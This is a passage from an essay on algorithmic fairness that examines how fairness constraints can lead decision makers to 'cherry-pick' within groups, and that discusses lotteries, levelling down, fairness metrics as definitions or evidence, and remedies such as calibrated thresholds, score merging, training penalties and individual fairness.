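Separate thresholds are enough if and only if bias does not change the order within each group. Goethals and colleagues assume scores vary continuously and ignore exceptions that affect a negligible share of people.

In their example, men and women with x years of education have the same fair probability of a high income, x/50. Because of discrimination, the recorded score for women is 10 per cent lower, at 0.9x/50. If the cut-off is 0.5 for everyone, men therefore need 25 years of education and women need almost 28. Lowering the cut-off to 0.45 for women means that both need 25 years. This corrects the bias completely, because discrimination lowered all the women's scores by the same proportion, which left their order unchanged.

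The proof uses the same idea. If the order is intact, each fair cut-off corresponds to a cut-off on the recorded scores in each group. If bias has reversed a pair of people, the first has the higher fair probability but the second has the higher recorded score. A fair cut-off between their fair probabilities accepts the first and refuses the second, which no threshold on the recorded scores can do.

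Suppose instead that bias lowers the scores of women from poor families by 30 per cent and leaves other women's scores unchanged. A woman from a poor family with a fair probability of 0.8 has a recorded score of 0.56, while a woman from a rich family with a fair probability of 0.7 keeps her score of 0.7. A fair cut-off of 0.75 would accept only the first woman, but no single cut-off for women's recorded scores can do this. The right decision therefore looks like cherry-picking to anyone who trusts the recorded scores. A college that knows the women's backgrounds could make that decision by using a cut-off of 0.525 for women from poor families and 0.75 for the others.

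Favier and Calders (2024), in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, give an example of how a bias against women can harm a man. A model biased towards men scores two men's CVs, one written in the first person and one in the third. It may score the second man higher because every "he" makes his sex easier to detect. Correcting the bias would then raise the first man relative to the second.

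Favier and Calders suggest that this kind of bias often affects people who resemble another group. If so, it could justify some of the reordering by group-blind methods, which favour people who resemble women. But in the admissions experiment described earlier, the researchers discriminated against a quarter of the women regardless of their records. The women whom the method passed over for having male-typical records were therefore as likely as other women to have faced that discrimination.

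Bias does seem to vary within groups in practice. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of AI tools that rate résumés, compared the ratings of résumés from six combinations of race and gender with those of résumés without names. The direction of bias varied with the tool, the type of résumé and the combination of race and gender. A single correction for all women could therefore help some women who had lost nothing and do too little for others.

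Where the bias lies also matters. If teachers gave poor women unfairly low marks, the fair probability is a better prediction, and a college that uses it is not cherry-picking. But if, as Binns suggests, discrimination at the college makes some students less likely to graduate, their actual chances are lower than their fair ones. A college that selects by fair probability then knowingly accepts some people with worse prospects than others it refuses. This is cherry-picking, but it can be justified, since these applicants would otherwise lose their places because of other people's discrimination. The college would also have a duty to reduce the discrimination, or the students it admits will suffer the consequences of failing.

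Reordering people within a group is not justified if the method has no information about which of them suffered from bias. Many of the methods that Goethals and colleagues tested changed the rankings within groups with no assumption that bias existed within them. When there is no such bias, the researchers recommend separate thresholds for each group, unless changing the data or the training improves the ranking within groups. They make an exception where the law forbids separate thresholds or the decision maker does not know who belongs to which group. A reversed threshold would be the right correction only if bias had reversed the group's entire ranking.

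### Lotteries

A lottery also departs from the order of scores, but it can be a fair way to choose between people with equal claims. Parfit mentions that when people cannot divide a good, justice may require a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance of getting it. The procedure alone then makes the result just.

Applicants with slightly different scores may have equally strong claims to a loan, as far as the bank can tell. Suppose two applicants have scores of 0.61 and 0.60, each estimated from the records of 400 similar borrowers. Sampling error alone is larger than the difference, and the chance that the first applicant is really the better risk is only about 61 per cent. If the bank chooses between them by tossing a coin, the loser has little ground for complaint, and the bank earns 0.05 less on average than it would by following the scores, on a loan that should earn about 3.

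This does not justify the lotteries that equalised odds requires. In the earlier example with group C, people with scores of 0.7 and 0.3 had the same 30 per cent chance of a loan. That difference in scores is far too large to be noise, and each time the bank lends to the weaker applicant instead of the stronger one, it loses 4. The bank holds the lottery to make its decisions about group C worse, not because the applicants' claims are equal.

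The bank should also announce the lottery and its terms, so that applicants can check that the draw did not favour anyone. If a model selects applicants at random without their knowledge, a refused applicant will probably assume that the bank judged them a bad risk.

### Levelling down

Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for creating equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. A hospital can reduce the gap by flagging more Black patients for follow-up, but this also causes more false alarms. Once false alarms are too frequent to flag any more Black patients, the hospital can still close the rest of the gap by flagging fewer white patients. More white patients then go without treatment for cancer, and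 no Black patient benefits.

According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, methods that enforce group fairness commonly level down, because changing the least certain decisions in both groups reduces accuracy the least. Levelling down and cherry-picking can each occur without the other. The hospital could level down without cherry-picking by using a stricter cut-off for white patients, and the earlier examples include cherry-picking without levelling down.

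| Cherry-picking rule | Compared with | Who loses | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy for older and younger applicants | No constraint | The ten strongest younger applicants and the bank | Five of the weakest younger applicants, if they want a loan they will probably default on |
| Equalised odds, with a lottery between two cut-offs in group C | A cut-off of 0.5 in group C | 70 people with a score of 0.7 and the bank | 30 people with a score of 0.3 |
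| Equal precision for groups of 20,000 and 1,000 | The best ordinary thresholds | The 86 strongest people in the small group | About 1,710 people in the large group and the bank |
| Equal precision in the college story | A lower cut-off for women | 40 women with a score of 0.6 | The staff, and eight women who will drop out |

The rules for equal accuracy and equalised odds level down, because nobody in the other group gains anything. The rule for groups of 20,000 and 1,000 does not level down, because it moves loans from the strongest people in the small group to weaker people in the large one. Under this rule, 91 per cent of the small group get loans, compared with 88 per cent without a constraint. Baumann proposes combining equality with a minimum level for each group, which makes levelling down impossible, but a minimum acceptance rate for the small group would not help the 86.

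In the college story, both plans lower precision for women equally, but only the lower cut-off gives more women a degree. Precision mostly matters to the college, so lowering it doesn't necessarily make women worse off. In cancer screening, by contrast, the patients depend on the share of cases the system finds.

### Is equality worth having if it helps nobody?

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin illustrates the objection with a world in which half the people are blind. Blinding the other half would make everyone equal, but many people find it abominable to suggest that this would improve the world in any respect. Temkin traces the objection to a principle called the Slogan, which holds that one situation cannot be better than another in any respect if it is better for nobody.

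Most people who value equality also value well-being, so they can say that blinding people would be much worse overall. Parfit (2012) argues that this reply does not answer the objection, because a moral theory should not make implausible claims even about what makes an outcome better in one respect. Someone persuaded by the objection could adopt the priority view, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off but no weight to how they compare with others. On this view, levelling down does not make an outcome better in any respect.

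Temkin defends equality by rejecting the Slogan. He considers it unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, and therefore bad in one respect, even if removing the inequality helps nobody. The Slogan also conflicts with other principles that many people accept, such as that people should fare as well as they deserve. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) attributes to Temkin and the philosopher G. A. Cohen the similar view that equality best describes justice before anyone weighs it against other values.

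This defence partly supports the lottery in group C. Before the lottery, the bank refused 20 per cent of the people in group C who would have repaid, and 40 per cent of the people in group D who would have repaid. People in group D had done nothing to deserve the higher risk, and the lottery makes the risks equal. But it creates a new inequality within group C, because the bank now lends to some people with a score of 0.7 and refuses others with the same score.

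The defence does not justify the college staff's plan. Temkin cares about how people fare, and admitting eight women who will drop out equalises two percentages without making women's lives any more equal to men's.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes be justified as a form of pressure. When Benton County, Oregon, faced a lawsuit to stop it from extending marriage to same-sex couples, it suspended all marriage licences until the dispute over the state's marriage law was over. A developer could likewise make a model temporarily less accurate for the group it serves best, so that the company has to improve it for everyone else. Hardt and colleagues also saw equalised odds as an incentive to collect better data. Such pressure could justify the lottery in group C for a while, but only if the bank can improve its predictions for group D.

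### When selection is a burden

When judges decide whom to detain before trial, cherry-picking means jailing one defendant while releasing a more dangerous one from the same group. Like a refused borrower, the detained defendant can complain that a riskier person was treated better. The defendant also has a stronger complaint, because a person who poses little risk has a claim to freedom regardless of how the judge treats anyone else.

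That claim would remain if the judge detained everyone. Fleisher describes a risk tool whose makers raise every defendant's score by the same large amount for no reason. The tool still treats similar people similarly, but every defendant can complain. In the Florida simulation, the judge who detained nearly all non-white defendants never cherry-picked, yet would have jailed many people who posed little risk.

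Mittelstadt and colleagues give a British example of equal treatment that made things worse. The law allowed the authorities to detain foreign nationals indefinitely without trial if they were suspected of international terrorism. After the House of Lords ruled against treating foreigners and British citizens differently, the government took powers to restrict the liberty of both.

Lotteries are also harder to defend here. A bank with one loan left has to refuse one of two equally good applicants, so it may as well toss a coin. But a judge with two equally low-risk defendants can usually release both, so detaining one at random would take away that person's freedom just to make a group's figures match.

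Accepting the wrong person also harms different people in lending than in court. A bad loan harms the bank and the borrower, who both agreed to it. When a judge releases a dangerous defendant, much of the harm falls on the victims of any new crime, who had no say in the decision.

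## What does cherry-picking show about the gap between fairness metrics and fairness?

A college can equalise precision between men and women by admitting eight women it expects to drop out. If that plan is unfair, equal precision is not sufficient for fairness. One unfair case is enough to prove this, so the argument holds even if some cherry-picking is acceptable. It does not show whether equal precision is necessary for fairness.

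### Meeting every criterion at once

In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher changes the earlier example of a college that picks minority applicants at random, so that the Black students it picks happen to graduate at about the same rate as the white students. Fleisher takes this to satisfy equal false positive rates. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, defines the criteria by expected rates, so a decision rule cannot satisfy or violate them by chance. By that definition, the college does not satisfy equal false positive rates.

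A bank that cherry-picks can pass many fairness tests at once without relying on luck. Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria from the literature, eight for yes-or-no decisions and three for scores. Group C from the earlier example has 100 applicants at each of the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose group D also has 400 applicants, but the bank knows less about them, so 160 score 0.75 and 240 score one third. Half of each group would repay.

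In group D, the bank lends to everyone with a score of 0.75. In group C, it uses the reordering rule described earlier, lending to 60 people with a score of 0.9, 90 with 0.7 and 10 with 0.3. It makes 160 loans in each group and expects 120 of them to be repaid. All four expected counts of correct and incorrect decisions match across the groups, so the bank meets all eight criteria for decisions.

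The bank can also meet the criteria for scores. In group C, it reports a score of 0.75 for everyone it accepted and one third for everyone it refused. These scores are calibrated, because 120 of the 160 accepted people and 80 of the 240 refused people would repay. The bank now meets all eleven criteria and appears to apply one cut-off to everyone. Yet it refused 40 people with a 90 per cent chance of repaying and lent to ten with a 30 per cent chance.

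Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, considers a similar manipulation, in which someone swaps the scores of a strong and a weak applicant from the same group. Eva's preferred criterion, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. The swap passes because it leaves the group's average score unchanged. Eva expects other group criteria to detect such swaps in many realistic cases, but they do not detect the bank's manipulation in groups C and D. Base rate tracking holds there too, since the average reported score is 0.5 in both groups.

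That example depends on the groups having equal base rates. When base rates differ, an imperfect rule generally cannot meet all the criteria, so honest and dishonest banks will both violate some of them.

### Does a fair rule have to meet the criteria?

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a fair decision maker will often violate criteria based on error rates, because of a problem called infra-marginality. Whether a bank holds two groups to the same standard depends on the marginal applicants, who only just get a loan or only just miss one. Error rates and precision also depend on applicants far from the cut-off, which is why they differed between the groups in the first lending example even though the bank used one cut-off for both.

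Hedden makes the point with an example that has no social background. Each person randomly receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly goes to one of two rooms. Room A ends up with 12 people whose coins have a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 0.125 chance. Room B has 10 people whose coins have a 0.6 chance and 10 whose coins have a 0.4 chance. An algorithm predicts heads whenever the chance is above 0.5. If the coins land exactly in proportion to their chances, the results are as follows.

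| Statistic | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Precision | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The algorithm ignores the rooms and uses the best available information, so it seems perfectly fair. Yet it violates all of the eleven criteria except calibration, even though the base rates are equal.

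In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply written with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. As Fleisher reports their argument, the algorithm reads each coin's own chance of heads from its label, whereas a real system predicts what one person will do from how other people behaved, and fairness criteria should apply only to the second kind of prediction. Fleisher answers by changing the example. Suppose a factory makes the coins in batches, every coin in a batch has the same chance of heads, and the labels are based on how earlier coins in the batch landed. The algorithm now predicts how each coin will land from how other coins landed, and it still seems fair.

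Fleisher doubts that even calibration is necessary for fairness. Imagine a city that decides which houses need lead paint removed. Missing a house could poison a child and the work is fairly cheap, so the city gives every house the maximum score of 10. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so a score of 10 means a higher risk for them than for white homeowners. This violates calibration, but nobody has grounds to complain.

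These examples show that no single criterion is necessary in every case, but a criterion may still be necessary for a particular kind of decision. Hedden also limits the argument to predictions, not the decisions people base on them, and acknowledges that race, unlike a room, affects the features that people have.

Cherry-picking gives a further reason to doubt that some criteria are necessary for fairness. If fairness required both equalised odds and lending in order of score within each group, the bank could treat groups C and D fairly only by lending to everyone or to nobody, because it predicts better for group C at every cut-off. Favier and Calders describe their Theorem 9 as a similar impossibility result for anyone who considers avoiding cherry-picking an ethical requirement. Anyone who thinks the bank can choose its borrowers fairly must therefore give up one of the two requirements.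 Equalised odds is easier to give up here because it only levels down.

### Metrics as definitions

Researchers often call these criteria "definitions of fairness". Fleisher traces this to two ways the criteria are used. An auditor who calls a rule unfair because it violates a criterion treats that criterion as necessary for fairness. A developer who trains a model to meet the criterion, and then calls the model fair, treats it as sufficient. A criterion that was both necessary and sufficient would define fairness. But if a criterion permits cherry-picking, a rule can meet it and still be unfair, so the criterion is not sufficient and does not define fairness.

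One can still defend the auditor's assumption. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes do not have the same prospects of benefit or harm. The right metric then depends on which features those are. If the relevant feature is whether a person would repay, the principle requires equalised odds, which the reordering rule in group C satisfies. If it is the score, people with the same score must have the same chance of a loan in every group. A bank that turned away everyone with a score above 0.9, whatever their group, would pass that test, because the principle does not require a bank to prefer stronger applicants to weaker ones.

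Fleisher objects to what he calls contextualism, the view that different criteria are necessary in different settings, because counterexamples also turn up within a single setting. Loi and colleagues describe a school that gives money to pupils who are likely to drop out without it, and argue that error rates should be equal for Black and white pupils. Fleisher changes one detail, so that the school deliberately gives more of the money to Black pupils to redress past wrongs. More Black pupils then receive money and still drop out, which makes the false positive rates unequal, but Fleisher considers the scheme fair. This counterexample relies on the contested view that affirmative action can be fair, which Fleisher openly assumes.

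Someone who still wants a definition of fairness could respond to the college staff's plan by also requiring that decisions follow score order within each group. The dispute over optimisation below is mainly about whether such additions can ever be complete.

### Metrics as evidence

Fleisher proposes treating a metric as evidence about whether a rule is fair. A suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt, although a murderer can avoid leaving fingerprints by wearing gloves, and a stolen weapon can have its innocent owner's fingerprints on it. Similarly, a metric can be useful evidence even if satisfying it is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

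How much an investigator can learn from a fairness metric depends on what else they know. Suppose a company designs a credit score to help people judge whether they can afford a loan. A fair score should mean the same thing for Black and white users, so poor calibration is a warning sign. If base rates differ between the groups, a calibrated score will have unequal false positive rates, but here that gap isn't a sign of unfairness. In pretrial detention, Fleisher gives a gap in false positive rates more weight than calibration, because it shows which defendants bear the risk of needless imprisonment.

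This account explains why forcing a rule to meet a metric can go wrong. Changing the evidence about something does not necessarily change the thing itself. Fleisher calls trying to improve something by changing the evidence about it "news management", an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. People who avoid news of approaching danger are no safer. A developer could equalise false positive rates in COMPAS by raising every white defendant's risk score, but black defendants would still face the same high rate.

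The college staff's plan is a clear case of news management. Unequal precision suggested that the college held women to a stricter standard, and the plan equalizes precision without changing the standard.

Fleisher assumes that the strength of evidence depends on how probable that evidence would be if the rule were fair. Suppose, using invented figures, that before any law required equal precision, 60 per cent of fair colleges and 20 per cent of unfair ones had it. Finding equal precision at a college would then triple the odds that it was fair. If the law required equal precision and every college complied, both figures would be 100 per cent, and the finding would no longer change those odds. The law might have made some colleges fairer, but an auditor could not use equal precision to identify them.

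Cherry-picking also supports Fleisher's case against the view that meeting a fairness metric in itself makes a rule somewhat fairer. Fleisher objects that very different processes can produce the same distribution of outcomes. In group C, for example, the lottery and the reordering rule give the same expected numbers of correct and incorrect decisions, so no statistic based on those numbers can explain why the reordering rule is worse.

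Some wrongs may not be detectable by any statistic. Suppose someone swaps a strong applicant's score with a weak one's within the same group, to give the group a bad record. Eva considers this an injustice to the group, but one that no statistic could detect, because it lies in the intention. Without that intention, Eva thinks the swap wrongs the strong applicant, but not necessarily the group.

Hedden distinguishes being unfair to a group from being unfair to individuals because of their group. The second description better fits the earlier example of the bank with a large and a small group. The 86 people the bank turned away would have received loans if they had belonged to the large group. The bank therefore treats them worse because of their group, even though a larger share of the small group gets loans than without the constraint.

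The evidence account is more useful to an auditor than to someone who has to choose a rule. It implies that equal figures can mislead, but it gives no general method for weighing them. Applying it also requires knowing what a fair college's figures would look like.

### Metrics as targets

Favier and Calders use Goodhart's law to explain the problem. This is the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. They think researchers should use fairness metrics to describe a model rather than train the model to improve them. They consider the metrics necessary for evaluating a model and stress that they are not criticising them.

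Goodhart's law is too broad to explain when cherry-picking happens. A profit-maximising bank sometimes has a reason to cherry-pick if it aims at equal precision, but never if it aims at statistical parity. Both are targets, so the difference must come from the measures themselves. Favier and Calders' theorems identify which properties of a measure rule out cherry-picking and which allow it.

The law describes the loss of evidence better. Once a college has to admit men and women at equal rates, equal rates no longer show that it assessed both groups with equal care. A target can therefore lose its value as evidence even when it gives a competent, well-meaning decision maker no reason to cherry-pick.

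Favier and Calders' remedy is to calibrate the scores first and then adjust the thresholds until the decisions meet the criterion, so the metric is still a target. In the college story, the remedy permits the lower cut-off for women but rules out the staff's plan, which is meant to reach the same precision but does not respect score order.

### Fairness beyond the decision

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) argues that metrics miss much of what matters because they cover only the moment of decision. Green calls this approach formal algorithmic fairness and contrasts it with a substantive approach, which involves asking whether a decision reflects or worsens a social hierarchy.

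Green's example is a risk tool that predicts perfectly which defendants will reoffend. It satisfies both equalised odds and sufficiency, and a judge who follows it never cherry-picks. But discrimination has left Black Americans in conditions that make crime more likely, so the judge would detain a larger share of Black defendants. Green considers this an injustice that better prediction cannot remove. The example goes further than cherry-picking because it shows that a rule can meet these criteria, respect the order within each group and still face a serious objection.

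One could object that this is a question of justice, not fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry covers complaints that do not compare one person's treatment with another's, and it treats the choice between the words "justice" and "fairness" as less important than the complaints.

Green recommends two kinds of reform. The "relational response" reduces the inequalities that precede the decision, for example by improving access to education and housing. The "structural response" reduces the harm an unfavourable decision causes. Green reports that several places stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Green does not want to turn this approach into another mathematical model, but accepts formal methods where neither the inequalities nor the decisions involve a social hierarchy.

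Reducing inequality before the decision would remove one cause of cherry-picking. If base rates were equal, a bank maximising ordinary profit would have no reason to cherry-pick under equal precision. Green points out that an imperfect rule could then satisfy both equalised odds and sufficiency. But a problem would remain for groups like C and D, whose base rates are equal, because the bank can meet both criteria only by making worse decisions about group C than it could.

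At the college, the structural response might mean hiring more staff and supporting students at risk of dropping out. That would weaken the staff's motive and help the women they expect to fail. But Green's approach would do less for the women with a score of 0.6 who lost places to women with a score of 0. Green is concerned with hierarchies between groups, and these women's complaint is about how the college treated other women.

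Hedden also recommends acting outside the algorithm, but for a different reason. Hedden thinks an algorithm can be fair even if its use has unfair effects, and that the remedy may lie in other policies. For comparison, a rush-hour driving charge in a city costs poorer drivers a larger share of their income. A government could keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners instead of adding complicated exemptions. Green would not accept that an algorithm with unfair effects is fair just because it judges everyone by the same standard.

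European law gives another reason to doubt that a statistic can show whether a decision rule is fair. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell explain in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that courts decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious the harm is and what evidence to admit. They call this "contextual equality" and argue that the law deliberately leaves these judgements to courts, so developers cannot write them into software in advance.

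Yet Wachter and colleagues also propose a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, which compares each group's share of the accepted people with its share of the refused people, among people who are alike in some relevant respect. They warn that without a common standard, people who want to discriminate could choose whichever metric suits them. They want courts to use the statistic as initial evidence and still interpret each case themselves, which brings their view close to Fleisher's. A college that picked women at random could still do well on the statistic, so a court would need other evidence to detect the random selection.

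In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend "bias transforming" metrics for achieving substantive equality. Green explains that a metric is instead "bias preserving" if a perfect predictor always satisfies it. Statistical parity is not bias preserving, but it still permits cherry-picking.

### Is fairness an optimisation problem?

The subtitle of Favier and Calders' paper is "Fairness is NOT an Optimization Problem". This is more plausible as a criticism of the objectives people use, which combine a measure of performance with a difference between groups, than as a literal claim. The literal claim is hard to defend because anyone who can tell fair rules from unfair ones can give fair rules a value of 1 and unfair rules a value of 0, and then maximise that value.

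The natural reply is that those objectives were incomplete. If cherry-picking is wrong, one can require the rule to follow score order within each group and optimise again. In the earlier example with a large and a small group, this costs the bank little, and the best applicants in the small group get their loans.

Favier and Calders' own advice supports this reply. For the criteria that never require cherry-picking, following their advice can lead to the same rule as solving the full optimisation problem. For equal precision, their advice amounts to optimising over a smaller set of rules.

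No useful rule can meet some combinations of constraints, such as equalised odds and score order in groups C and D. An optimiser can detect the conflict and calculate how much would be lost under each option. But someone still has to decide whether to relax the order, the metric or the demand for a useful rule before a programmer can turn that decision into weights.

The order constraint can also leave other kinds of unfairness in place. The judge in the Florida simulation who detained nearly all non-white defendants was already following score order. A bank could also discard its information about a group's members, so that picking borrowers at random would not appear to break the order. One could forbid this too, but only after noticing that the constraint allows it.

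The constraint can also be too strict. It would stop a college from making allowances for applicants who could not afford a private tutor. An exception for tutoring would require a judgement about which advantages should count.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* argues that justice and fairness have no natural formulation in a framework concerned only with prediction. This argument counts more against using only scores and outcomes than against optimisation itself, because an objective could also include the effects of a refusal or the risk to a crime victim. People would still have to decide how much each of these matters.

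Favier and Calders want decision makers to make these choices openly, as policies, after the scores are ready. Decision makers could correct for known bias or adopt affirmative action by using a stated threshold for each group. The college would then have to publicly defend a lower cut-off for women, and could not present eight expected dropouts as the solution to a mathematical problem.

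## How can cherry-picking be detected and prevented?

A bank with accurate scores can avoid cherry-picking by setting a separate cut-off for each group. Other remedies suit decision makers whose scores are unreliable within a group, who want to build fairness into training, or who are not allowed to treat groups differently.

### Calibrated scores and open thresholds

Favier and Calders recommend calibrating the scores first and then setting an open threshold for each group, partly because calibrated scores let developers measure the type and extent of bias in the data. Outsiders can also read and dispute published thresholds, which they can't do with a penalty inside a training objective.

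The decision maker loses nothing by this approach under statistical parity, and the bank lost little under equal precision in the earlier example with a large and a small group. The decision maker usually still cannot satisfy equalised odds or sufficiency, and so has to accept a gap between the groups.

The two steps have to come in that order, because scores trained to meet a fairness criterion can hide cherry-picking. A calibration test would not reveal it, as in the bank example, where the scores for groups C and D were calibrated. An auditor therefore needs the scores from before any fairness step. The auditor should also check how well those scores separate people who repay from people who default, since a model that gives everyone the base rate is also calibrated.

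### Merging misleading scores

Scores that are calibrated only for the population as a whole can put a group's members in the wrong order. Okati and colleagues correct this by merging neighbouring scores until, in every group, a higher score never means a lower chance of being qualified. Each merged score is the average of the old ones, weighted by the number of people who have them, so the scores remain calibrated.

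The aim is to keep as many distinct scores as possible. Finding the best solution is computationally intractable in general if the algorithm may merge any scores. Allowing it to merge only neighbouring scores makes the problem manageable and ensures that nobody overtakes a person who originally had a higher score.

A simple approach is to merge the first two neighbouring scores that are in the wrong order for some group, and repeat until no such pair is left. This can merge more scores than necessary. In the following example, equal numbers of people from two groups have each score.

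| | Score 0.3 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share qualified in group 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Share qualified in group 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The two lowest scores are in the wrong order for group 1. If the algorithm merges them, 40 per cent of group 2 applicants with the merged score are qualified, but only 20 per cent of those with the top score are. It then has to merge all three scores, so the employer can no longer distinguish between applicants. Merging the two highest scores instead leaves two usable scores. From the lower score to the higher, the share of qualified applicants rises from 40 to 50 per cent in group 1 and from 20 to 40 per cent in group 2. Okati and colleagues find the best solution by working up from the lowest score. For each possible top block of merged scores, their algorithm records the best way to merge the scores below it.

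In Okati and colleagues' census experiment, correcting a model for groups defined by citizenship reduced its 15 scores to nine and lowered the highest from 0.86 to 0.82. An employer who wants five qualified people on a shortlist would therefore need about 6.1 candidates with the top score instead of 5.8. Okati and colleagues point out that the correction moves the burden of a poor model from the applicants to the employer. They suggest that the employer reconsider using the model if very few scores remain.

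Merging scores turns a wrong order into a tie, but does not identify the stronger applicants. In the earlier example of a bank with only two scores, 0.4 and 0.6, the minority applicants were in the wrong order. The algorithm would give all 200 applicants a score of 0.5, and the bank could no longer distinguish majority applicants with a 37 per cent chance of repaying from those with a 62 per cent chance. A bank that is allowed to use group membership can do better by scoring the minority separately. Merging is more useful to a bank that cannot see an applicant's group when it makes the decision. Okati and colleagues also let the user accept small reversals to keep finer scores.

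### Penalising swaps during training

For developers who still want to include fairness in the training, *Within-Group Fairness* (Kim, Yu and Kim, 2023) proposes a penalty that discourages the model from reordering people. It compares the model's decisions with those of a model trained without a fairness constraint. Within a group, the new model may accept people the original refused or refuse people the original accepted, but it should not do both, because that would reverse part of the original order. The violation in a group is the smaller of the share of people newly accepted and the share newly refused.

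The training then minimises

prediction error + λ · (gap between groups) + η · (violation within groups),

where λ and η set the weight of each penalty. For statistical parity, Kim and colleagues also try a directional version, in which the group with the lower acceptance rate should only gain acceptances and the other group should only lose them.

The table gives their results for a neural network on the Adult income data. In each case, the acceptance rates of men and women differed by about three percentage points.

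| Training | Women who gained acceptance | Women who lost it | Men who gained acceptance | Men who lost it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity only | 350 | 13 | 86 | 945 | 0.837 |
| With the general penalty | 239 | 27 | 31 | 1,156 | 0.840 |
| With the directional penalty | 224 | 18 | 28 | 1,178 | 0.839 |

The directional penalty reduced changes in the wrong direction from 99 to 46 without lowering accuracy, but all of the improvement was among men. Slightly more women lost an acceptance than before, and far fewer gained one, because the model reached parity more by refusing men than by accepting women. A constraint on the order within groups therefore does not prevent levelling down.

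Results on other data were mixed. On COMPAS, a neural network trained for statistical parity changed 14.2 per cent of decisions about the worse-affected group in the wrong direction, and the penalty reduced this only to 12.0 per cent. Under equal opportunity, the penalty sometimes had no effect. Kim and colleagues attribute these weak results to the fact that training uses a smooth substitute for the count of changed decisions. A model can improve on the substitute while the count stays the same or rises.

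The penalty also depends on the original model ranking people correctly within each group. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that historical bias operates between groups, not among members of the same group. But if bias has fallen mainly on women from poor families, the penalty will preserve the model's incorrect ranking among women.

### Audits of rankings

An auditor can look for reordering by comparing each person's score before and after a bias mitigation method is applied, as Goethals and colleagues did. They plotted the original scores against the new ones and divided the chart at the cut-off on both axes. One corner contains the people who moved from refusal to acceptance, and the opposite corner those who moved from acceptance to refusal. If a group has members in both corners, the method has reversed the order of some of them.

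The auditor also needs the final decisions, since some methods change only those. The auditor should use the organisation's real cut-off, because an employer with 20 vacancies learns little from a comparison at a default cut-off of 0.5.

Such an audit depends on the original ranking, which may be inaccurate or biased. Retraining the original model several times without a fairness constraint would at least show how much the order changes by chance. If adding the constraint changes the order much more than that, the difference needs an explanation, such as evidence that bias affected some members of the group more than others, but it does not prove that the new order is unfair.

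Totals can sometimes expose cherry-picking if the auditor also knows how many people have each score. In the college story, the staff's plan admits 48 women, and on average 36 of them would graduate. Admitting the 48 women with the highest scores would produce 40.8 graduates on average. The shortfall of 4.8 is about twice the standard deviation of the number who would graduate, so one year's results would be weak evidence and several years' results much stronger. But an overconfident model would produce a similar shortfall, so the auditor would have to rule that out. A simpler warning sign is a precision below the group's base rate, because the college would then have done better by choosing at random.

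### Similar people, similar chances

*Fairness Through Awareness* proposed a different safeguard, individual fairness, which requires a decision maker to treat similar people similarly. Dwork and colleagues state the condition as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every two people x and y.

Here d(x, y) is a distance between 0 and 1 that measures how different people x and y are for the purpose of the decision. M(x) gives person x's chance of each outcome, and D measures how far apart two people's chances are. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between their chances of acceptance. Dwork and colleagues want the distance d to be public and open to challenge, and suggest that a regulator might set it. The decision maker then chooses the highest-utility rule that meets the condition.

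Suppose the distance between two loan applicants is the difference between their scores. Applicants with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 can differ by at most 0.3 in their chances of a loan, and two applicants with a score of 0.9 must have the same chance regardless of group. This condition prevents the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a business chooses weak members of a group to give the group a bad record. The business cannot refuse the group's best members without also refusing equally good applicants from outside it. A college that vets majority applicants carefully but picks minority applicants at random also violates the condition, because a strong majority applicant is sure of a place and an equally strong minority applicant is not.

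Both protections rely on comparing people across groups, and statistical parity may be impossible if those comparisons are strict. For this case, Dwork and colleagues match each member of the disadvantaged group to a mixture of people in the other group. The matching keeps the total distance between matched people as small as possible, uses everyone in the other group equally often, and keeps similar members of the disadvantaged group similar. Each member of the disadvantaged group then gets the average chance of a favorable outcome among the people they were matched with.

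For example, suppose half the majority applicants have a score of 0.9 and half have 0.5, while half the minority applicants have 0.7 and half have 0.3. The best matching links the stronger minority applicants to majority applicants with 0.9 in 70 per cent of cases, and links the weaker ones to them in 30 per cent of cases. It cannot separate the stronger and weaker minority applicants further because the distance between them is only 0.4. If the stronger and weaker majority applicants have chances of 1 and 0.6 of getting a loan, the corresponding minority chances are 0.88 and 0.72. Both groups average 0.8, and the stronger minority applicants have a better chance than the weaker ones. The bank cannot reverse this order because it does not choose the matching.

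A score threshold avoids cherry-picking but can violate individual fairness. A cut-off of 0.5 accepts someone with a score of 0.51 and refuses someone with 0.49, so their chances of acceptance differ by 1 although their scores differ by only 0.02. A lottery in which each applicant's chance equals their score satisfies individual fairness but sometimes picks the weaker of two people.

### Objections to individual fairness

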